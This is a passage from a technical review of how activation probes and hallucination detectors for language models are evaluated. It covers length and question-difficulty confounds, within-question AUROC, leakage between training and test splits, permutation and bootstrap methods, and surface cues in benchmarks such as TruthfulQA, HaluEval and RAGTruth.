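Comparing answers with the same label gives a better slope here. The score does not change with length among the true answers or among the false ones, so there is nothing to subtract. A score that measured only length would still fall to chance under this method. However, the method requires labels and assumes that length affects the score equally in both classes.

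In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) made a similar adjustment when they examined a confidence score based on a model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on the PopQA question set, the score's correlation with answer length was −0.16, but only −0.02 after they held correctness fixed. Most of the correlation therefore arose because wrong answers were longer and had lower scores. On a second set, TriviaQA, the correlation weakened only from −0.23 to −0.18, so correctness explained much less of it.

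### When controlling for length changes the conclusion

Controlling for length can raise a probe's AUROC. If a probe gives longer responses higher scores in a dataset where longer responses are more often wrong, length lowers its AUROC. Althoubi found this with a probe that reads the last token, where residualising the scores on length raised the AUROC from 0.466 to 0.510. The corrected AUROC is close to chance, so length was masking little truth signal, though the original figure might have suggested that the probe ranked answers slightly backwards.

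Althoubi converted scores and lengths to ranks before residualising. This handles any relationship that steadily rises or falls, even a curved one, but not the earlier example in which the true answers had the middle length. Althoubi applied the same correction to a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait". For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, having fewer of these words predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.807 before residualising and 0.474 after, so the count had mostly been a measure of length.

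For Gemma-3-12B, the same correction lowered the AUROC of the hedging count from 0.467 to 0.148. The correction itself may have produced this low value, which taken literally means that hedging more than expected for a given length was a strong sign of a correct answer. If most responses contain no hedging words, those responses all start with the same score, and subtracting a line fitted to length then ranks them by length in reverse. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model on MATH-500, so reversing the ranking gives 0.107, which is not far from 0.148. A residualised score can therefore have no overall correlation with length and still rank most of the examples by it.

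A result can also seem to be caused by length when it has another cause. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) studied methods that trace social bias to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. These methods score each head based on its activity during fair and unfair responses. In Alam's data, a response is unfair if it picks one of two social groups, for example as more trustworthy, and fair if it declines to choose.

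Alam scored the heads of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct a second time, comparing long with short responses instead of fair with unfair ones. The two sets of scores correlated at −0.950, which suggested that the supposed bias heads were tracking length. Unfair responses were usually short, though, so this data could not separate the two explanations.

To separate length from fairness, Alam put the same 60 questions to the model under four prompts. The two original prompts asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. The two new ones asked for either a detailed explanation or one short sentence, to produce long unfair responses and short fair ones. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and measured their score for each response. Over all the labelled responses, this score correlated with length at −0.758, but the pattern did not hold within each prompt.

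| Prompt | Labelled responses | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | 0.725 |

Alam treats the last row as decisive, but those responses averaged only 10 tokens and varied little in length, which would weaken any correlation. The differences between prompts are more convincing. The prompts that produced the shortest and longest responses both raised the head score, while the prompt asking for a detailed explanation produced responses of intermediate length and lowered it. A score that only tracked length could not follow this pattern. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the score, compared with 43% for length.

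If Alam had only residualised the original data on length, most of the score would have disappeared, and length would have seemed to be the cause. But ruling out length does not show that the heads measure bias. Among the one-sentence responses, the unfair label coincided with naming a social group in 59 of 60 cases, so the heads might respond to the group's name instead.

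## Scoring true against false answers to the same question

Matching on topic or length controls only for the features a researcher has thought to measure. A stricter method compares true and false answers that a model has given to the same question. This holds everything about the question constant, including its subject, wording and difficulty for the model. The answers can still differ in length and wording.

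### Within-group AUROC and the choice of weights

If group g has T_g true answers and F_g false ones, it contains T_g × F_g true-false pairs. Its AUROC is

A_g = (W_g + ½ E_g) / (T_g × F_g),

where W_g is the number of pairs in which the true answer scores higher and E_g is the number of ties. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, has no pairs and drops out. The within-group AUROC is a weighted average over the groups that remain:

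A_within = Σ v_g A_g / Σ v_g.

The researcher has to choose the weights v_g. Setting every v_g to 1 counts each question equally, and setting v_g to T_g × F_g counts each pair equally.

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right five times, which gives 25 pairs of one true and one false answer. A probe scores the true answer higher in 20 of them, for an AUROC of 0.80. The model gets the second question right nine times, which gives nine pairs, and the probe ranks three of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.33. The average AUROC is 0.57 if each question counts equally and 0.68 (23/34) if each pair counts equally.

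Weighting every question equally shows how the probe does on a typical question, but the average is noisy because a question with a single pair of true and false answers counts as much as one with 25 pairs, even though its AUROC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Weighting questions by their number of pairs reduces this noise but favours questions that the model gets right about half the time. A paper should say which weighting it uses, since the same scores can give quite different averages.

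Medical statisticians use a similar average when a disease marker also varies with something else, such as age. *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2009) introduced a covariate-adjusted ROC curve. (An ROC curve plots the share of patients a test correctly flags against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, and AUROC is the area under it.) If the marker separates patients from healthy people equally well at every age, the adjusted curve is the same as the curve for each age. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of those curves. Janes and Pepe used it to measure how well prostate-specific antigen detects prostate cancer after adjusting for age.

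Their method compares each case with controls with the same covariate value, then averages over the cases. If the cases are true answers and the covariate is the question, this amounts to a third choice of weights, v_g = T_g.

### Splitting the pooled AUROC into two parts

Every true-false pair in a dataset comes either from one group or from two different groups. The pooled AUROC is therefore

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_between,

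where w is the share of pairs that come from one group, A_within uses pair weights, and A_between is the AUROC over the other pairs.

In the earlier example with two topics, the topic-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.5 on the 32% of pairs from the same topic and 0.941 (6,400/6,800) on the rest. The pooled AUROC was therefore 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.941 = 0.80.

The more groups a dataset has, the less A_within affects the pooled AUROC. TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, has 817 questions. If each had one true and one false answer, there would be 817 × 817 ways to pair a true answer with a false one, and only one in 817 of those pairs would come from the same question. A probe that ranked every same-question pair correctly and one that ranked them all backwards could have pooled AUROCs that differ by only 0.0012.

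Question difficulty can't inflate the pooled AUROC of a dataset built this way. A score that depends only on the question takes the same values among the true answers as among the false ones, so its pooled AUROC is 0.5. Differences between questions can still make the pooled AUROC much too low, as topic offsets did. Suppose a probe scores each true answer 1 point above its question's average and each false answer 1 point below, and the averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The within-question AUROC is 1, but the between-question and pooled AUROCs are both only 0.61.

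### Question difficulty as a confound

Letting a model answer freely and then labelling its answers can inflate a probe's score, because the share of correct answers varies between questions. The activations for an answer also carry information about the question, since the model processes the two together. A probe can therefore learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, and score well without assessing any particular answer. Bulut's score for maths problems showed that difficulty alone can give a high AUROC.

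A score that depends only on the question is the same for true and false answers, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Some published detection methods produce such a score by design. Lexical similarity, for example, measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question agree with each other. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) reports that it had a pooled AUROC of 0.729 for one model on TyDiQA-GP, a set of questions that each come with a passage containing the answer. Such a score can help someone decide when to distrust a model, but it can't help them choose between two of its answers to the same question.

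### Three detectors scored both ways

Sharma and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B and marked an answer correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer. They compared three detectors trained on the models' activations. HARP uses the final layer, ACT-ViT applies a small transformer to activations across many layers and tokens, and LOTUS, their own method, compresses summaries of nine middle layers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random splits, and the within-question figures use pair weights.

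| Model and dataset | Detector | Pooled | Within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | HARP | 0.775 | 0.678 |
| | ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.785 |
| | LOTUS | 0.878 | 0.821 |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | HARP | 0.796 | 0.678 |
| | ACT-ViT | 0.891 | 0.835 |
| | LOTUS | 0.892 | 0.827 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | HARP | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| | ACT-ViT | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| | LOTUS | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP | HARP | 0.750 | 0.759 |
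| | ACT-ViT | 0.794 | 0.805 |
| | LOTUS | 0.825 | 0.813 |

On TruthfulQA, every detector scored lower within questions. HARP's score fell by 0.10 with Qwen and 0.12 with LLaMA, while the other two detectors' scores fell by between 0.06 and 0.07. All three still scored well above 0.5, so difficulty explains only part of their pooled performance. On TyDiQA-GP, no score changed by more than 0.03, and four of the six rose slightly, possibly because the passage supplies the answer, so the model's accuracy depends less on whether it had learned the fact in training.

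The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers built the test set. Sharma and colleagues included every question for which all ten answers were wrong. These questions contribute many pairs to the pooled AUROC but none to the within-question AUROC, so a detector that recognises them improves only its pooled score. With fewer of them in the test set, the drop might have been smaller.

Other measurements can depend on the mix of questions even where the AUROC hardly changes. For Qwen on TyDiQA-GP, Sharma and colleagues estimated how many directions the activations spread across. In samples with equal numbers of true and false answers, the estimate was 2.0 to 2.2 times as high for false answers as for true ones. When they drew one true and one false answer from each question, the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6. The true answers in the first comparison may have come from fewer questions,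 which would make their activations more alike.

### Two attempts at the same logic puzzle

A further test is whether a probe can predict which of two attempts will succeed before either has stated an answer. Kirin (2026) studied this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* with Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. Kirin averaged the activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and left out attempts that had stated an answer by then.

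On a first set of 599 questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote. But the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof, which describe only the question, reached 0.686 on the same attempts.

Kirin then chose an analysis in advance for a second set of 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, an increase of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The increase had been 0.153 when the baseline included only token confidence.

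On that test alone, the activations might have seemed to contain little information beyond difficulty. But when the probe compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, it scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The baseline used the same facts about the question for both attempts, so only token confidence could move its result away from 50%.

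The 74% does not show that the probe assesses the reasoning. A text-only baseline given the same 48 tokens scored 75%, so the probe may have used only information available in the visible words. Kirin also found that in 78% of the 237 pairs from all questions, the incorrect attempt went on to state its answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. It may have been detecting attempts that would answer early, which were usually wrong on this task. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but not for how the model goes about answering.

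The result has not clearly replicated elsewhere. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). On the logic task with a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance, but also effects large enough to matter.

### Probes that read only the question

Many probes use the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. All sampled answers to a question share that activation, so the probe's within-question AUROC is always 0.5. If the model answers each question only once, there are no same-question pairs to compare.

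Researchers can instead measure how much the activations add to a prediction made from the question alone. *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe) calls this improvement incremental value and treats it separately from adjustment. For a probe, this means comparing it with a classifier that is given the question but not the model's activations.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, made this comparison using a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. They converted each question into a vector with sBERT, a sentence-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. Because sBERT is so small, they assumed that it knows few facts and that what it does know is unrelated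 to what LLaMA knows. The classifier's performance is the AQE, and the estimated contribution of the model's own knowledge is

performance from activations − AQE.

AQE measured by AUROC ranged from 0.667 to 0.826 across six datasets, so a classifier could predict LLaMA's mistakes fairly well without any information about its activations.

The highest value came from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. LLaMA's accuracy varied sharply between ParaRel's domains, and in many it was close to 0 or 1, so a classifier could do well by identifying the domain. Some of the variation came from incomplete answer keys. For example, the key for Daniel Bernoulli's field accepts only "physics", so a reasonable answer that names another field he worked in counts as wrong.

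Seo and colleagues then split two of the datasets so that no domain appeared in both training and test data. The table gives AUROCs before and after. Explain is a dataset of questions with long answers.

| Dataset | Domains in test data | Question alone (AQE) | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Seen in training | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel | New | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Explain | Seen in training | 0.694 | 0.847 |
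| Explain | New | 0.619 | 0.686 |

On ParaRel, a classifier given only the question achieved most of the probe's original performance. On new domains, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.18, but its lead over the question-only classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues interpret the larger lead as greater use of information about the model. Part of the increase, however, comes from the question-only classifier scoring lower on new domains, which left more room for improvement. On the original split, it scored 0.826, so even a perfect probe could add only 0.174. The activations provided 35% of the possible improvement on that split and 30% on the new one. On Explain, the probe's lead fell from 0.15 to 0.07.

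Subtracting one AUROC from another does not cleanly separate two sources of information. If the question and the activations both indicate that an item is hard, the subtraction attributes all the information they share to the question. AQE can also be too low, because a larger text model might predict difficulty better than sBERT does.

### Difficulty categories in a small-model study

Grouping questions that should be about equally hard can reduce the effect of difficulty. Kazei's benchmark does this with 784 questions in three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in these categories was 62%, 33% and 20%, respectively. Kazei compared a probe on the end-of-prompt activation with the best of four classifiers based on the question. One of the four also received the category, which was designed to reflect difficulty,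 so it is a strong test.

The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher than the best baseline's on all questions, 3.0 points higher on questions from before the cutoff, and 2.5 points lower on obscure facts. These differences were no larger than the variation between test folds. In 30 balanced subsamples, the probe kept its lead on all questions combined, but its leads within categories were consistent with zero. Most of what the probe predicted about Qwen's correctness could therefore be predicted without Qwen's activations.

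The same method did find a clear signal for refusals. Among questions from after the cutoff, the probe was 9.6 points better than the best baseline at predicting whether Qwen would refuse or give a wrong answer. So the probe's small lead for correctness does not simply mean that it was too weak to detect anything.

The lead for correctness was much larger in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3-1.7B. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, it was 24.9 points for Llama and 4.4 points for Qwen. On TriviaQA, it was about 21 points for Llama, roughly twice Qwen's. Model size does not seem to be the reason, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei points out that Llama was trained to refuse questions it tended to get wrong.

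Llama's lead may still partly reflect question difficulty. A classifier that sees only a question's words can't easily tell how famous an unfamiliar name is, but a language model's activations may contain that information. The comparison between models is more informative here, since Qwen's activations added much less beyond the same question-based classifiers.

### An earlier result that pointed the other way

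*FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on activations from the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. For Llama-2-7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy was 72.9% on data with about equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The same kind of classifier trained on the model's word embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them, reached 52.3%, close to chance. The paper concluded that the difficulty of the question did not contribute to its results.

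The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Word embeddings don't reflect how the words in a question relate to each other, and pooling them into a single vector loses the word order. A classifier could fail on that vector even if a reader could easily tell that the question was hard. sBERT is a better test because it encodes the question as a whole. MedMCQA also covers only medicine, so it gives a classifier fewer differences in subject to use than ParaRel does.

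Alnuhait and colleagues ran this check on one model and one dataset. Their highest accuracies were on another dataset, MMLU, where classifiers for most models exceeded 90%. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy on MMLU was 91.9% with the full question and 91.7% without its last three tokens. Such high accuracy on incomplete questions makes it plausible that the classifier relies on a shortcut in the question, and MMLU would have been a more useful dataset for checking this.

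### Keeping answers to a question on one side of the split

All answers to the same question should go into the same split, either training or test. Otherwise, a probe can learn during training that answers to a particular question are usually false, then use this to classify other answers to that question in the test data. Sampled answers can also be nearly identical, so splitting them can put close copies of training examples, with the same labels, in the test data.

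Splitting answers at random mixes almost every question. With ten answers per question and a quarter of the answers held out, the chance that a question appears on both sides is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

Splitting by answer and splitting by question produce training and test sets of nearly the same size, so a reader can't tell from the number of examples which split a paper used. Sharma and colleagues found that HARP's released code splits by answer. On NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into a search engine, HARP's AUROC for Qwen was 0.810 with that split and 0.677 when they split by question. LOTUS's AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.793. On TriviaQA, which has far more questions, ACT-ViT's fell by less than 0.01.

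The same error can occur when a researcher builds several examples from one source item. Kirin reports that this inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model, because related examples ended up in both training and test data. Cross-validation within the training data, for example to choose a layer, should also keep all answers to a question in the same fold.

### Shuffling labels inside groups

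A permutation test estimates how high a score could be by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, recalculates the AUROC each time, and counts how often it is at least as high as the real one. Shuffling all the labels together breaks the link between difficulty and label, as it does for topic, so a probe that detects only difficulty would score higher with the real labels than with nearly every shuffled set.

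Shuffling the truth labels only among answers to the same question keeps the number of true answers to each question fixed. In the two-topic example, shuffling within each topic always leaves the topic-only classifier's pooled AUROC at exactly 0.80. This equals its real score, so the test correctly finds no evidence that the classifier detects truth within a topic.

If the researcher used the labels to choose the best of several layers or settings, each shuffle of the labels should repeat that choice. Kazei's probe accuracy is the highest across 29 layers, so it would tend to exceed the baseline slightly even if the activations contained no extra information. A check with shuffled labels indicated that leads of about one percentage point over the baseline should not count as evidence.

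### Resampling whole questions

Pairs from the same question are not independent. Five true and five false answers make 25 pairs but have only ten scores, so one unusually low score for a true answer can put five pairs in the wrong order. Treating the pairs as independent can therefore make a confidence interval much too narrow.

The usual solution is a bootstrap that resamples questions. With 200 test questions, the researcher draws 200 at random with replacement, takes all the answers to each, and calculates the AUROC. If a question is drawn twice, the copies count as separate groups. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. To compare two probes, the researcher should calculate both AUROCs on the same resamples and take the difference each time, because a resample with many hard-to-rank pairs will usually lower both.

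Resampling questions makes little difference for Kirin's 73 pairs. It gives an interval from about 64% to 83%, compared with 64% to 84% when the pairs are treated as independent. The pairs came from 43 questions, so most questions contributed only one or two.

When each question has ten answers, treating same-question pairs as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues had about 2,000 such pairs in each TruthfulQA test set. If those pairs were independent, the standard error would be about one percentage point, but the within-question AUROCs varied between splits with standard deviations of 1.9 to 8.1 points. Some of that variation comes from retraining the detectors on different questions, which a bootstrap of one test set would not capture. Reporting results over several splits by question, as they did, captures variation from both the training questions and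 the test questions.

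## Testing whether the text alone gives the answer away

True and false answers to the same question can still differ in ways that have little to do with truth. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting false model output, and found that false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. Answers can also differ in who wrote them. In MedHallu, a medical benchmark, the true answer is a conclusion from an earlier dataset and a language model wrote the false one, so a probe could score well by recognising machine writing.

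Even a single cue in the wording can distinguish true answers from false ones better than chance. In TruthfulQA, 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones. The questions are about common misconceptions, so "no" is often the right reply. Ranking answers only by whether they open with a negation gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.06)/2, or about 0.60.

### Running the baseline alongside the probe

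A text-only baseline shows how well the text alone predicts the label. The researcher trains a classifier on the text of each answer, or on simple counts from it, and compares its score with the probe's. For a fair comparison, the classifier and the probe should use the same examples, labels and training/test split.

The true and false answers to a question should both be in the training data or both in the test data. Separating a matched pair can lower a classifier's score, although separating sampled answers to the same question can inflate it. Suppose "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is in the training data and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is in the test data. A classifier based on words will have learned to associate "Australia" with true answers, so it will tend to label the second statement true. This baseline then scores too low, and the text seems to give away less than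 it does.

A researcher who trains the probe on one dataset and tests it on another should do the same with the baseline. A second baseline, trained and tested within the target dataset, is also useful because the target may contain cues that the first dataset lacks. The probe and baseline should also be scored within the same groups, so if the probe's AUROC compares only answers to the same question, the baseline's should too.

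The baseline should not contain facts about which answers are true. This is a risk with a language model, though not with six counts. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B chose the true TruthfulQA answer 83% of the time without seeing the questions. It may have used surface cues, but it could also have used stored facts, such as that watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs. If a probe only matches a baseline like that, the probe may still be detecting truth. Running several baselines, from word counts to sentence embeddings, makes the result easier to interpret.

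### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

*PARALLAX*, by Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu, compares 22 detection methods with a text-similarity baseline. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and a few on 11 other models with two of those datasets. Four of the six datasets supply ready-made true and false answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated.

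The table gives AUROCs for their baseline and two supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's method, here a logistic regression on the last token. DRIFT, the new method, uses differences between activations at four layers. For comparison, the second column gives the score Namjoo and colleagues obtained from six surface cues on their own versions of the datasets.

| Dataset | Text similarity | Six surface cues | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
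|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | – | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth | – | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.97 (part copied from HaluEval) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On HaluEval, text similarity does as well as DRIFT. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced the ready-made answers with freely generated ones, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They conclude that flaws in the datasets explain much of the field's reported progress.

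That conclusion is well supported for DRIFT on HaluEval, but less so for the other methods. On RAGTruth, nearly all the methods scored between 0.39 and 0.57, although one reached 0.78. But 15 of the 22 methods also scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on HaluEval, where the text alone nearly gives the answer away. Since those 15 did poorly even with that cue, its removal can't explain their failure on RAGTruth's freely generated answers.

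### A baseline with one value per pair

The formula for the text-similarity baseline is

s = cos(tfidf(r_false), tfidf(r_ref)),

where r_false is the false answer and r_ref is the reference answer. TF-IDF turns a text into a vector with one number per word, which is larger for words that are frequent in that text but rare in the others. The cosine measures how similar the two vectors are.

The published formula gives one value, s, for each pair of answers. If the false answer is "Sydney" and the reference is "Canberra", the answers share no words, so s is 0 for both. This test uses one true and one false answer per TruthfulQA question, so a score that is the same for both must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. *PARALLAX* reports 0.69, so the published formula can't be the full calculation.

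There are two ways to adapt the formula to rank single answers. One is to replace r_false with the answer being scored, so that each answer is compared with the reference. But if the true answer is itself the reference, it scores 1, and every false answer with different wording scores less. The AUROC is then close to 1 on any dataset, because the method has the answer key. The better option is to train a classifier on the words of each answer:

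s(r) = v · tfidf(r) + c,

where the weights v and the constant c come from labelled training answers. This ranks new answers without a reference.

The datasets are still flawed, despite the problem with the formula. The six surface cues need only one answer at a time, and they gave nearly the same scores on HaluEval and TruthfulQA.

### Is HaluBench freely generated?

The scores of 0.91 on HaluBench are the main positive result in *PARALLAX*. Both probes averaged about 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models. However, Namjoo and colleagues found that HaluBench copies 10,000 of its 14,900 examples, with their labels, from HaluEval. On those examples, a classifier that used only six surface cues in the answers had an AUROC of 0.971.

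Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 HaluBench examples. If these were a random sample, about two thirds came from HaluEval, where false answers are nearly five times as long as true ones, so the probes may have detected length. Their best single detector did about as well with 20 training examples as with the full training set, which fits this explanation because a large difference in length is easy to learn from so few examples. The probes may also detect something about truth, but the score of 0.91 is weak evidence for it without a better text-only baseline on the same examples.

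### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

The near-chance scores on RAGTruth conflict with the 0.894 that Rathmayr and colleagues reported for their probe on the same benchmark. Chance variation in the test set is too small to explain the gap, because even with 100 test responses, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.06.

The clearest difference is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses, whereas *PARALLAX* trained on 400 of its 500. DRIFT also has 49,164 input features, over 100 for each training response. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe overfitted even with the larger training set. With default settings and all 5,120 features from Qwen2.5-14B, it had a training AUROC of up to 0.9995 but a test AUROC of only 0.801. Reducing the features to 512 raised the test AUROC to 0.894, and stronger regularisation worked about as well.

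The probes also used different parts of the model. DRIFT used layers 60% to 85% of the way through, while Rathmayr and colleagues chose layers nearer the middle. SAPLMA used only the last token, which Rathmayr and colleagues found much weaker than averaging over the response. They also used a model that had not written the responses, but this matters less because RAGTruth's responses come from six older models and Llama-3.3-70B did not write them either.

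Neither paper varies these factors in a way that shows which one matters most. But answer length alone predicts the RAGTruth labels better than chance, so probes that score 0.47 probably did not use even length. This suggests a problem with how they were trained, and the result is poor evidence that activations contain no information about unsupported answers.

### Surface cues in TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues audited the newer version of TruthfulQA, which gives one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. They described every answer by six numbers:

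- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it uses hedging words such as "probably"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

A logistic regression on these numbers, with both answers to a question in the same fold, had an accuracy of 68.9% and an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the two negation cues lowered the AUROC to 0.592, while removing hedging lowered it only to 0.707. "Nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones, and "no" in 195 true answers and 49 false ones.

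To reduce these cues, Namjoo and colleagues developed an algorithm called Audit-Prune. It fits the six-cue classifier and gives each pair the score

b = Σ |β_f| × |d_f|.

Here β_f is the classifier's weight on cue f, and d_f is the difference between the pair's true and false answers on that cue, in standard deviations. The sum includes only cues on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset's averages. True answers contain more negations on average, so an extra "not" raises the pair's score if it is in the true answer and adds nothing if it is in the false one.

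The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC reaches a chosen limit. It then restores any removed pair that does not push the AUROC back over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, it removed 403 pairs and restored 89, leaving 476 pairs with an AUROC of 0.528. Removing pairs in the order of their initial scores, without refitting, never brought the AUROC below 0.583.

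The final AUROC is low partly because the algorithm used the same six cues to choose the pairs, so we can infer little from it about other cues. Namjoo and colleagues also point out that a classifier given only answers can miss cues that depend on the question, such as how many of the question's words an answer repeats.

Word-based filters can also clean a probe's training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The examples they generated with GPT-4o relied too much on particular words, so they changed how they generated the data, then used a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, to remove examples dominated by words such as "minor" and "trivial".

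### Do model rankings survive the pruning?

Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open-weight models by accuracy on the full TruthfulQA and again on the 476 pairs left after pruning. The rank correlation was 0.915 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.99). Random subsets of the same size typically preserved the ranking slightly better, with a mean correlation of 0.961, though 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. Some change in the ranking would be welcome if it came from models that had relied on the cues.

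Pruning also changed the mix of topics. It kept 78 of the 100 questions in the general "misconceptions" category, but only 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions. A difference between a model's scores on the two versions could therefore come from either the cues or the topics.

### Truth probes on answers with reversed cues

To test whether truth probes rely on the cues, which model rankings do not show, Namjoo and colleagues built 131 new questions on which the cues point to the false answer. The true answers are short, direct statements without negations or hedges, while the false ones are longer, open with a negation and contain a hedge. In one example from their instructions, the question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The true answer is "Knuckle cracking creates harmless gas bubbles in joint fluid," and the false one is "No, knuckle cracking does not typically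 pass without consequence to your joints."

Another 131 questions have answers written without regard to the cues. A language model generated both sets, a second model checked them, and the researchers verified the answers against written sources.

They then trained logistic regressions on the representations of nine models, using the full TruthfulQA, random sets of 476 pairs, or the cleaned set of 476. For the six generative models in the table, these classifiers are ordinary truth probes on averaged final-layer activations. The figures show how often each probe scored the true answer above the false one, which is the within-question AUROC because each question has one pair.

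| Model | Reversed cues: full | Reversed cues: random 476 | Reversed cues: cleaned 476 | Natural answers: full | Natural answers: cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.332 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.473 | 0.513 | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.492 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
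| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.588 | 0.444 | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.634 |
| Six surface cues only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 | 0.679 |

The Llama probe trained on the full TruthfulQA preferred the false answer in 73% of the reversed pairs. Training on the cleaned set lowered this to 55%, while training on random sets of the same size did not help. This is good evidence that the cues in TruthfulQA affected what the probe learned. The improvements were statistically significant for Llama, SmolLM2 and Phi, but not for the Qwen models.

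The wording of the false answers may also explain some of the low scores. These answers use convoluted negations, and an automatic check flagged 40 of the 131 pairs because the rewriting might have changed the false answer's meaning. A probe could fail on such sentences without relying on the cues. But the wording is the same whichever training set the probe used, so it can't by itself explain why scores improved after the training set was cleaned. With the cleaned set, Llama's score was still slightly below chance.

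### Equal scores and higher scores

*PARALLAX* flags any method whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the text baseline's and attributes that method's performance to how the dataset was built. This goes too far, because two classifiers can have the same AUROC and use different information. Suppose a probe and a baseline both score 0.70. If they use the same cue, combining them still gives 0.70. If their errors are independent and their scores follow bell curves with equal spread, combining them gives about 0.77.

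If a probe and a surface classifier score the same on a dataset, the dataset provides no evidence that the probe is better. On HaluEval, where the surface classifier scores 0.98, even a perfect truth probe could score only 0.02 higher.

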